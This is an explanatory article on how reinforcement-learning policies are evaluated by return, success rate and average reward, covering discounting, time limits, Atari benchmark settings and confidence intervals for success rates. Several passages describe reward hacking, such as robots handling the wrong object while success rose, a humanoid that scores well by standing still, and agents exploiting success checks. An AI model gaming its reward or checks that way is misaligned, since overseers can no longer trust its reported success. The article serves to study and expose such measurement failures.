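# Return, success rate and average reward as measures of reinforcement-learning policies, and where they mislead

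## What it means to evaluate a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that picks an action based on what the program observes. Evaluating a policy means measuring how well it does its job, usually to choose between it and another policy. The three most common measures are return, the total reward a policy collects in one attempt at its task; success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes the task; and average reward, the reward it collects per step in the long run.

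### A task with five cells

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a task small enough to check by hand. The agent, the program that makes the decisions, starts in one of the three middle cells of a five-cell column and moves up or down at each step. The run ends when the agent reaches either end cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The environment is everything outside the agent, which here means the column, the rules of movement and the rewards. The cell the agent occupies is the state, each move is an action, and one run from the starting cell to an end cell is an episode.

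Suppose the agent always starts in the centre cell and follows one of three policies. The first always moves down. The second flips a coin in the centre cell and moves down from the other two cells. The third flips a coin in every cell.

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as (S, A, p, r). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. A further distribution gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

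Together these fix the probability of every possible episode, so a policy can have a definite score even when no two episodes are alike. In many real tasks the agent observes only part of the state, as a robot does through its camera. The policy then has to act on those observations, but the scores are defined in the same way.

Each of the three measures takes a line:

- The return of an episode with T steps is G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, and the policy's score is its expected return, E[G], the mean over all the episodes it could produce.
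- The success rate is Pr(success), the probability that an episode meets a stated criterion.
- The average reward is the limit of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n] / n as the number of steps n grows without end.

Average reward is mainly used for tasks that can go on forever, but it also works here if the agent returns to the centre cell whenever an episode ends. The always-down policy takes 2 steps per episode, and each coin-flipping policy takes 4 on average. The last column is the expected return divided by the mean episode length.

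| Policy | Expected return | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always down | 1 | 100% | 1/2 |
| Coin flip in the centre, down elsewhere | 1 | 100% | 1/4 |
| Coin flip everywhere | 1/2 | 50% | 1/8 |

Return and success rate agree in this table only because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Two of the policies always reach the bottom, so they tie on both measures, but average reward separates them because one takes more steps. Discounting, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, would also separate them. Whether the extra steps matter depends on what the task is for.

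### Scoring the policy, the algorithm or the reward

Evaluation is simplest when the policy is fixed. The evaluator stops all learning, runs the policy for some number of episodes and averages the results. For example, *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a video-and-language model, typically runs 20 evaluation episodes per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. It turns off the random exploration used in training and judges success by a signal that the agent never receives while learning.

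Scoring an algorithm requires evaluating more than one of the policies it produces. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, defines an algorithm as a process that interacts with a Markov decision process and produces a policy. Running it again with another seed, the number that fixes its random choices, produces another policy. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy to a single rat and an algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Timing one rat through a maze measures only that rat, so a claim about the subspecies requires many rats. Policies from the same algorithm differ partly because their networks start from different random weights, and partly because each learns from the experience its own actions generate.

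*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) treats the performance of algorithm i on environment j as a random variable, X_ij, and each training run draws one value of it. The experimenter chooses the metric. The paper uses the mean return over an entire training run, including early mistakes, which favours fast learning as well as a good final policy. This mean can differ from the final policy's return. In a maze experiment by Patterson and colleagues, one agent's discounted return averaged 0.827 over its whole training run, while the policy it had reached by the end earned between 0.84 and 0.86.

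*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) shows both levels, policy and algorithm, in one experiment. The experimenters trained six policies, each from a different seed, and tested them all on the same 1,000 starting conditions. A thousand episodes are enough to estimate one policy's success rate to within about 3 percentage points. For the algorithm, the sample size is six training runs, not 6,000 episodes, so the paper reports a standard deviation across the six runs. *SOLE-R1* used three seeds in simulation but only one on the real robot, so its real-robot figures describe particular policies, and a reader can infer almost nothing from them about how a second training run would turn out.

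There is a further complication. A single training run passes through a long sequence of policies, and someone has to decide which one to report. Performance often falls as well as rises along the way. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared three rules in common use:

- report the last policy;
- report the policy that looked best on recent training episodes;
- stop at intervals to test the current policy on fresh episodes, and report the winner.

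They ran proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each, and estimated each policy's true expected return from 500 fixed starting states. Selecting by fresh testing gave a better policy than either rival rule in about 66% of comparisons, and another 8% were tied. Where the latest policy had fallen furthest below the best one so far, selecting by fresh testing gave a better one every time. So two teams can run the same algorithm with the same seeds and publish different scores because their software keeps different checkpoints (policies saved during training).

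Evaluators also score reward functions. Designers often cannot write down what they want as a formula, so they have a program learn a reward function from human judgments. The common way to test the learned reward function is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain that this test can reject a good reward function or accept a bad one. A good one fails if the training algorithm does a poor job of maximising the reward. To see how a bad one can pass, suppose users prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, so the reward function appears correct. If the way to A is blocked, the agent goes to C, the outcome users like least.

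Their alternative compares two reward functions without training anything. It removes the differences that could never change which policy is best, then measures how closely the remaining rewards correlate over a broad set of possible moves. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) similarly checks how far two reward functions agree when they rank whole sequences of states and actions. Both methods need a trusted reward to compare against, which is rarely available outside benchmarks, so most practitioners are left with the indirect test. That test has a particular weakness when the reward comes from human approval. As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, approval then serves as both the training signal and the test, so errors in one tend to recur in the other.

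### True values and estimates

A policy's expected return is a fixed number, but nobody can normally compute it because it averages over every episode the policy might produce. Evaluators instead estimate it by averaging the returns of the episodes they run. They estimate success rates the same way. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot policies, treats each trial as the toss of a biased coin with an unknown probability p of success, and estimates p as s/n after s successes in n trials. This estimate can differ noticeably from p. The policy that flips a coin everywhere in the five-cell task has a true success rate of 50%, yet about one ten-episode test in six would show seven or more successes.

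A confidence interval puts a range around such an estimate. For the mean of n independent results, Patterson and colleagues give the common formula M ± t × SD / √n, where M is the mean and SD the standard deviation. For 95% confidence, the multiplier t is 4.303 with three results, 2.262 with ten and 1.962 with a thousand. If ten episodes have a mean return of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 43 to 57. With a thousand episodes and the same mean and standard deviation, it narrows to about 49.4 to 50.6.

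The 95% is a property of the procedure. If many people repeated the experiment and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean. The interval also doesn't measure how much returns vary between episodes. After a thousand episodes, the mean is known to within a point, but individual returns still vary around it by 10 or more.

All of this assumes that the sample represents the whole, and ten results may not. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with a deep neural network, on a small benchmark called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of training runs end very badly. A sample of ten runs will include no bad ones about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and the sample in their example had none. Its average was far too high, and four of the intervals they tried did not contain their best estimate of the true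 mean. The bootstrap, a method that recomputes the mean on many random resamples of the data, needed about 20 runs to give accurate intervals.

They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, but papers still rely on fewer. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), for example, reports 95% bootstrap intervals from three seeds, with 32 test episodes per task. These intervals are better than none, but a failure that occurs in one training run in twenty will not appear in any of the three runs 86% of the time.

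### From "A scores higher" to "A is better"

Even if the test was large enough to rule out chance and policy A does have the higher score, concluding that A is the better policy requires five premises. Running more episodes of the same test would not support any of them.

1. The quantity added up, and the period it covers, are the ones that matter. In the five-cell task two policies tie over an episode and differ per step, so a verdict depends on which of these the user cares about. Researchers do not always hold the choice constant even within one experiment. Castro notes that agents playing Atari video games, a standard benchmark, usually train on discounted rewards, while papers report undiscounted totals.

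2. The average over episodes is the right summary. A delivery robot that earns 120 on half its trips and nothing on the rest has a mean of 60, and it beats one that earns 50 every time. A hospital waiting for blood would want the second robot.

3. The policies tested represent what the algorithm produces. Someone who will deploy the very policy that went through the test can skip this one. It matters for any claim about the algorithm, or about what the next training run will give. Too few seeds can undermine it, and so can selection: as Patterson and colleagues show for the choice of training settings, the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the truth even when all the candidates are equally good. The winner needs a fresh test.

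4. The test environments represent those of interest. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on it, over several subsets of the Atari games, and the ranking of the two changed with the subset. Even a single game can hide more than one environment. Some software libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and others wait until the game is over, and that setting alone can change scores a great deal.

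5. The reward or success criterion ranks behaviour as the designers would. *SOLE-R1* counts an episode as a success if the goal condition holds at any step, so a robot that puts an object in place and then knocks it away still passes. Trouble can also grow behind a sound criterion. In robot experiments with a learned visual reward, *CriticHack* (2026) found that task success rose during training and so did the number of episodes in which the robot handled the wrong object. The reward model still told successes from failures, so a practitioner who checked only its accuracy and the success rate would have found nothing amiss. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a policy obtains high reward by behaviour that fails the intended goal.

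## What episodic return adds up

Return is a weighted sum of rewards, and changing the weights or where the sum stops can reverse the ranking of two policies. In many experiments, both are settings in a software library rather than features of the task. A reader comparing two published scores may not know what the settings were.

### Discounted and undiscounted return

Return as defined so far is undiscounted: every reward in the episode counts in full. The discounted return of an episode with T steps gives later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

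G_γ = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

With γ = 1 the two are equal.

Suppose policy A earns +10 immediately, policy B earns +15 after 50 steps, and neither earns anything else. Without discounting, B has the higher return, 15 to 10. With γ = 0.99, B's reward is worth 15 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 9.1, so A has the higher return. The order switches at a discount factor of about 0.992. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) calls a threshold of this kind the critical discount factor, the smallest value at which the best policy by discounted return also has the highest undiscounted return.

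A common rule of thumb is that an agent with discount factor γ has a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. *Observe and Look Further* (2018), a paper on training agents to play Atari games, describes raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 as extending the horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. Rewards lose weight gradually, with no sharp cut-off at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its weight.

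Designers can also use discounting to favour reaching a goal sooner, as it does in the five-cell task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the undiscounted sum lacks this incentive.

Discounted and undiscounted return can favour opposite policies. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) construct a task with two states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1. From the second state, the agent can leave, which gives another −1 and ends the episode, or go back to the first state for a reward of γ. At γ = 0.99, circling forever has a discounted return of −1 and leaving has −1.99, so an agent that maximises discounted return never leaves. Without discounting, leaving is better because its return is −2, while the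 return from circling falls by 0.01 each lap, without limit.

Yin and colleagues can build this trap for any γ below 1, but only because they change the reward for going back along with γ. If that reward stays at 0.99, leaving becomes the better policy once γ passes about 0.997. A high enough discount factor would therefore remove the trap in this task. In a large task, however, nobody can work out the threshold by hand, and very high discount factors make training harder.

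### Why agents train on one and report the other

Undiscounted return is the natural thing to report. In an Atari game, it is the player's score, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the primary measure of performance on that benchmark. The evaluation function in Stable Baselines (*Source code for stable_baselines.common.evaluation*) also adds up each episode's raw rewards without discounting and, by default, averages the totals over ten episodes.

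Yet agents usually score better on undiscounted return if they train on discounted rewards. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) tested this with proximal policy optimization on simulated robot tasks, using 30 training runs per setting. The part of the algorithm that predicts future reward used a discount factor of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. The factor that gave the highest undiscounted return was always below 1, and a factor of 1 usually lowered that return.

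Noise is part of the reason, because an undiscounted prediction has to cover every chance event until the end of an episode, which may last 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues found that noise was not the whole reason by giving the predictor extra samples of what might happen next, which should have helped or at least done no harm. At γ = 0.99 the results roughly matched that expectation, but at γ = 1 the extra samples made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. The team infers that a network has more trouble learning useful features when it must predict over a longer period.

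The mismatch is therefore a compromise, in which the agent pursues a slightly wrong target because it can learn that target better. It is less clear how often this does real damage. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, the clear demonstrations came from small tasks with known solutions. Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, is a larger case. In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues ran soft actor-critic, a discounted algorithm, on Swimmer with 30 seeds per setting. The algorithm failed at the default discount factor of 0.99 and solved the task only after they had tuned that factor carefully.

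Castro recommends that papers state every discount factor used in training and the one used in evaluation. The training value may differ between algorithms because designers tune it. The evaluation value must be the same for all of them, and for Atari it is normally 1. If two agents trained with different discount factors are each evaluated with their own, each may score higher than the other by its own measure.

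### Episode length and constant offsets

Even without discounting, episode length can affect how return ranks policies. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step and a bonus of 10 for finishing. A policy that finishes in 15 steps has a return of −5, while one that crashes after 2 steps, ending the episode with no further penalty, has a higher return of −2. Adding 1 to the reward at every step changes these returns to 10 and 0, which reverses the ranking.

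| Policy | Steps | Return at −1 per step | Return after adding 1 to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes | 15 | −5 | 10 |
| Crashes | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the crashing policy has the higher return. The change reverses this ranking, even though it applies equally to every step.

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × T to the return of an episode with T steps. Here the finishing policy gains 15c and the crashing policy 2c, so the order switches once c exceeds 3/13, or about 0.23. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. If all episodes from a given state have the same length, or the task never ends, a constant offset raises every return equally and doesn't change which policy is best. If episodes can end at different times, it can. In their example, a grid world, the reward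 is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward is changed to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

Discounting changes the added amount from c × T to c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which still depends on T.

Penalising an agent at every step can lead it to end the episode early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this with a simulated pendulum. When each step carried a penalty and leaving the permitted range ended the episode, optimisation could drive the pendulum out of range to avoid further penalties. The two usual remedies are a penalty for ending early and a bonus for every step the agent stays "alive". In the example above, any crash penalty greater than 3 would give the finishing policy the higher return.

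A survival bonus is a form of reward shaping, an extra reward meant to guide learning, but it can come to dominate the score. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes this problem in Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body that is supposed to run. Humanoid earns 5 points for each step on which it has not fallen, so a policy that stands still for the full 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Earlier papers had treated returns of 2,500 or 5,280 as success. Standing still easily passes the first threshold and falls only about 300 points short of the second. The 2018 paper used a threshold of 6,000. It also subtracted the survival bonus during training, because its search method kept settling on policies that stood still, and restored the bonus for evaluation so that the scores stayed comparable with other work.

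The same trouble appears when a program learns the reward function, because the learned rewards may all have the same sign. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents on rewards learned from demonstrations. When the rewards were always positive, every episode ran to the time limit and the agents failed to learn the tasks. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode, but in a task with several possible endings, they produced shorter episodes and a lower success rate than the paper's neutral reward.

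That result also shows how a biased algorithm can look good when its bias happens to suit the task. *DERAIL* (2020) checks for this with two versions of a simple task. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward at every step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does badly on the first version and well on the second, so running both reveals the bias.

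### True endings and time limits

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard library of environments, divides the ways an episode can end into termination and truncation. An episode terminates when it reaches a state after which no more reward is available, such as when the robot has fallen or the player has won. Truncation means that the experimenter stopped the episode at a time limit, although it could have continued.

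The return adds up the same rewards whether an episode terminates or is truncated, but the agent should learn different things from the last step. Most algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come from it. That value is zero after termination, but after truncation the algorithm should use its own estimate of what would have followed, which is known as bootstrapping. Current software such as *rl-triton* (2026) builds in this distinction, but the older OpenAI Gym did not separate the two clearly.

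Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a true ending, the best policy may cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later. If the algorithm treats the finish as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued. The second policy is safer but scores lower over the laps of the race.

Which policy is better depends on whether the time limit belongs to the task. When it does, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tell the agent how much time remains. Suppose, for example, that an agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap for +1, after which each step in the trap gives −1. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, but an agent cannot do this if it cannot tell which step is last. When the limit is only a convenience for training, Pardo and colleagues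 bootstrap at the cut-off.

They tried both methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. With a 300-step limit and knowledge of the time left, the robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end. The dive raises the 300-step return, but the robot would fall if the episode went on. With bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. A 300-step test could rank the diving policy above one that keeps hopping for hours.

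Handling the cut-off correctly also helps training. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for simulated robots that often reach the limit, and notes that papers often don't document this choice.

### Settings in Atari games

Researchers usually run Atari experiments through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that connects a learning program to an emulator of the 1970s console. Castro reviews the settings in this software and the libraries around it, and argues that several change the decision problem the agent faces.

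Reward clipping limits each training reward to the range from −1 to 1. Most agents use it because points vary enormously between games, and clipping lets one learning rate serve every game. Training then treats a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 the same, although the reported score still uses the real points. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the effect in Bowling. The highest score comes from ten strikes in a row, for which the game gives a single reward of 300. Clipping reduces that reward to 1, so the agent learns to avoid strikes and knock pins down one at a time.

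Researchers can also end an episode when the agent loses a life. DQN's original experiments did this in training, but tested the agent over whole games. Ending the episode sets the value of any state after the loss to zero, which makes the agent cautious. The effect on scores is mixed. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a research library of that name, found that the setting helps in some of the simpler games, and cites earlier work in which it hurt because the agent could not learn the true consequences of losing a life. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. By Castro's account, the setting is nevertheless on by default in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 but off in Dopamine and Gymnasium, so switching libraries without adjusting the defaults can change the training problem.

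Frame skip makes the emulator repeat each action for a fixed number of frames, usually four. It changes how often the agent can react, but not how the game awards points. It also lengthens the discount horizon in game time, because the discount factor applies once per decision. At γ = 0.99 and a skip of 4, the 100-step horizon covers 400 frames, or about 7 seconds of play. At a skip of 16, it covers about 27 seconds. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports an effective skip of 16, which came from a built-in skip of 4 combined with another skip of 4 in a layer of code around it.

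Castro tested some of these choices by running DQN with each setting varied in turn, using five seeds and plotting the mean score with 95% intervals. The experiments covered:

- frame skip;
- frame stacking, which is how many recent frames the agent sees at once;
- whether the agent has all 18 joystick actions or only those that do something in the game;
- whether losing a life ends the episode.

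Castro reports that each setting could have a large effect on performance. The results are learning curves with no summary number, and each setting was run with only five seeds, so they are stronger evidence that the settings matter than of how much they matter. The results do not cover reward clipping, for which the Bowling case is better evidence.

The length of the experiment determines which stage of learning the score describes. The original DQN standard was 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at 60 frames a second. (Castro's paper says 38 hours, apparently by mistake.) A later benchmark allows 400,000 frames, just under two hours, and other papers have used 4, 40 or 100 million. Castro cites earlier work in which the ranking of algorithms depended heavily on the length, and asks researchers to state it and explain how it serves their question. Machado and colleagues add that length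 should be measured in frames, not episodes. In many games better players survive longer, so a fixed number of episodes gives faster learners more training data.

### When every method shares the settings

When every method in a comparison uses the same reward settings, the choice of settings doesn't matter if it leaves the order of the methods unchanged and the researcher only wants to know that order. Suppose policy A has a higher average return than policy B. Adding a positive constant to every reward keeps A ahead if A's episodes are on average at least as long as B's. If A's episodes are shorter on average, a large enough constant puts B ahead.

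Changing the time limit in Atari games did not change the order of two algorithms. Toromanoff and colleagues compared Rainbow with Rainbow-IQN, their extension of it, under three limits on the length of a test game. The figures are medians over 58 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record.

| Time limit | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% |
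| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% |

Every score depends on the time limit, though Rainbow-IQN leads overall at each limit. In individual games, the limit can obscure how agents compare. In easy games such as Atlantis the agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in a 30-minute game as in a 5-minute one, and all the strong agents tie at the highest score the limit allows. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five training runs and Rainbow in none, a difference that a short limit could largely hide.

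Comparing algorithms by return can mislead when the setting suits some methods better than others. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared algorithms on two standard versions of Hopper, with 30 seeds each. The OpenAI Gym version gives a bonus for staying upright and ends the episode when the robot falls. The DeepMind Control version has an extra joint, gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls, with no reward while it is down. In the Gym version, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, did at least as well as soft actor-critic. In the DeepMind version, neither received any reward, while soft actor-critic struggled but learned something.

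To test whether early termination explained the gap, Voelcker and colleagues removed only that feature from the Gym version. Soft actor-critic and ALM scored about the same as before, while MBPO scored lower. Early termination therefore does not account for most of the difference between the two benchmarks. But the test does show that a shared setting can lower one method's score without much effect on the others, contrary to the assumption in the reply.

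Shared settings also don't help if they reward every agent for the wrong behavior. Agents trained on clipped rewards all have the same reason to avoid strikes in Bowling, so even a fair comparison between them only shows which is best at knocking down single pins.

Settings often differ between papers. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* used a skip of 16 in all its Atari runs, so its own agents all played under the same rules, but its scores are not comparable with published ones at a skip of 4. Different settings can change a score by about as much as the progress that researchers are trying to measure. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with all 18 actions, no signal for lost lives and some randomness in the controls, its median score fell from the published 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop of 1.59 percentage points is close to the 1.8 points that separated Rainbow from DQN when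 both trained under the same rules.

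## What a success rate shows and how many trials it needs

A success rate does not depend on several of the settings that can reverse a ranking by return. It uses no discount factor, and adding a constant to every reward does not change a fixed policy's success rate. After s successes in n trials, the estimate is p̂ = s/n, which is the mean when a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Interpreting this estimate requires knowing how success was defined, and more trials make it more precise.

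Much of the work on what success rates show and how many trials they need comes from robotics, where each trial requires a robot and usually a person's time. Many of the policies tested learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from rewards, but the statistics are the same because they depend only on whether each trial succeeded.

### The success criterion

*Meta-World* (2019) introduced a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The paper explains that reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is, so it gives each task a success criterion, typically that the object is close enough to its goal position. Under the current rules, in the Farama Foundation's *Evaluation*, researchers judge agents by whether they meet this criterion, not by the reward they collect in training. In the multi-task version, each agent gets 50 episodes per task, one for each goal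 position it trained on. An episode counts as a success if the agent meets the criterion at any step.

The evaluation tools end an episode as soon as the agent succeeds, so an agent that fails can earn a higher return than one that succeeds. Suppose an agent can earn up to 10 points per step for being near the goal, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps. An agent that hovers just short of the goal at 8 points per step collects 4,000 points, while one that finishes the task at step 100 collects at most 1,000.

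Ending the episode at the first success also means that nobody sees what would have happened next. To see how much such choices matter, suppose a robot has 30 seconds to place a cup within 5 cm of a mark, and runs ten episodes:

- in six, the cup reaches the mark and stays there;
- in two, the cup reaches the mark and the robot then knocks it away;
- in one, the robot is still carrying the cup across the table at 30 seconds and places it correctly at 40;
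- in one, the cup ends up 7 cm from the mark.

| Criterion | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Within 5 cm at any moment in 30 seconds | 80% |
| Within 5 cm at the end of 30 seconds | 60% |
| Within 5 cm at any moment in 60 seconds | 90% |
| Within 10 cm at any moment in 30 seconds | 90% |

The robot behaves identically in all four rows.

Published success criteria vary widely. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that 98 state a success criterion, no two of them the same. For grasping, one paper requires the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. A third paper scores every result under two sets of tolerances, and the success rate for the same episodes can differ by nearly 20 percentage points between them. In a fourth, the tester measures the error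 when the controller predicts that it has reached the goal and stops, so the policy partly determines when its success is measured.

The time limit on episodes can change a policy's success rate. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), the Toyota Research Institute tested policies on turning a mug the right way up, in simulation and on real robots. The policies succeeded more often on the real robots, although simulation should have been easier. Simulated episodes stopped at a fixed limit, even if the robot was about to finish, while an operator decided when to stop the real ones. When the team cut off the real episodes at the simulator's limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

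Success rates also depend on the starting positions. The Toyota team notes that it could easily raise or lower its success rates by changing how varied the starting conditions were. It aimed for tasks on which policies succeed about half the time, because a task that every policy passes or every policy fails cannot show which policy is better. A 50% success rate in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of how useful the robot would be in a kitchen, and the team treats the differences between policies as its main result.

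Success rates reported on the same benchmark may not measure the same thing. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that Meta-World had gone through numerous undocumented changes since its release, which prevent a fair comparison between papers that used different versions. Agents can also learn to exploit a success check, just as they can exploit a reward.

### What the rate leaves out

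A policy that completes 90% of a task every time and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use this example to argue for measuring partial progress as well.

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, tested five general-purpose robot policies on 120 simulated tasks, with ten episodes per task. They recorded whether each episode succeeded and, as a score from 0 to 1, the share of intermediate steps completed. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 29.7% of episodes on simple tasks and 13.5% on complex ones, but its partial score was slightly higher on the complex tasks, at 0.44 against 0.39. The policy often got well into a long task but failed to finish it.

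A success rate also doesn't measure speed, unless the time limit is tight enough that slow attempts fail. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, with overexposed lighting, π0.5 and another policy, π0-FAST, both succeeded every time, but π0.5 took 13.9 seconds on average and π0-FAST took 9.6 seconds.

A successful episode can also include mistakes. In one that the same benchmark counted as a success, the robot first dropped a milk jug short of the bin, then put the wrong object, an orange, in the bin. For this reason, the benchmark logs wrong objects, drops and gripper collisions separately. An evaluator who cares about such damage can record it as a separate measure.

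A success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, one of the Toyota team's policies succeeded in 33.5% of 200 episodes. In 89 of the 133 failures, the robot never left its starting pose. An engineer would look for a different fault if the robot had reached for the cup and dropped it.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting several measures alongside success rate and describing the failures in words. It notes that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criterion for success. Abuelsamen counted 89 papers, out of 113 on robot hands, that report an experiment on a real robot, and 19 of those 89 omit the number of trials.

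### The margin around one success rate

A robot that succeeds in 9 of 10 trials has an estimated success rate of 90%. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), p̂ is the estimated rate and n is the number of trials. Here the margin is 19 points, so the interval runs from 71% to 109%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%. After 10 successes in 10 trials, the same formula gives a margin of zero, even though ten trials can't prove that the robot never fails.

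The Wilson interval avoids both problems. The simple formula uses the observed rate to work out how much results should vary. Wilson's method goes through every possible true rate p instead, works out how much results would vary if p were correct, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The ends of the resulting interval are

(2s + z² ± z√(4s(n − s)/n + z²)) / (2(n + z²)),

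with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For s = 9, n = 10 and z² = 3.84, the top of the fraction is 21.84 ± 5.35 and the bottom is 27.68, so the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. If the true rate were at the lower end, 59.6%, the standard error over ten trials would be 15.5 points, and the observed 90% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. The interval excludes lower rates because the observed 90% would be more than 1.96 standard errors above them.

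| Trials | Interval if half succeed | Interval if 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 87% to 93% |

The interval is widest when half the trials succeed. In that case the margin on each side is z / (2√(n + z²)), and solving for n gives the number of trials needed for a margin w:

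n = z²/(4w²) − z².

For a margin of 10 points, w = 0.1 and n comes to 92.2, so the evaluator needs 93 trials, which Abuelsamen rounds up to 100. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of trials, from 21 at 20 points to 93 at 10 points and 381 at 5 points.

Few robot experiments run close to that many trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, put the usual number at 20 to 40. Abuelsamen found that among papers on robot hands that state a count for each task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common count is 10. An evaluator can pool tasks to get a more precise success rate, as Yang and colleagues do with 1,200 episodes per policy, but that rate describes the whole set of tasks. They warn that with ten episodes, the rate for any single task is only a coarse indication.

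Simulation can replace some of the real trials. Badithela and colleagues run a policy many times in simulation and repeat a small number of those runs on the real robot under matching conditions. The matched runs give an estimate of the simulator's error. If the policy succeeds in 70% of all simulated runs, but its success rate in the matched runs is 8 points lower on the robot than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 62%. The confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in both the correction and the simulated rate. In their experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25%. It saves no trials when the simulator poorly predicts which real trials will succeed, because the correction is then as uncertain as an estimate from the real trials alone.

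### When no trial fails

Suppose a robot completes all of its n trials. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that the result has not made implausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

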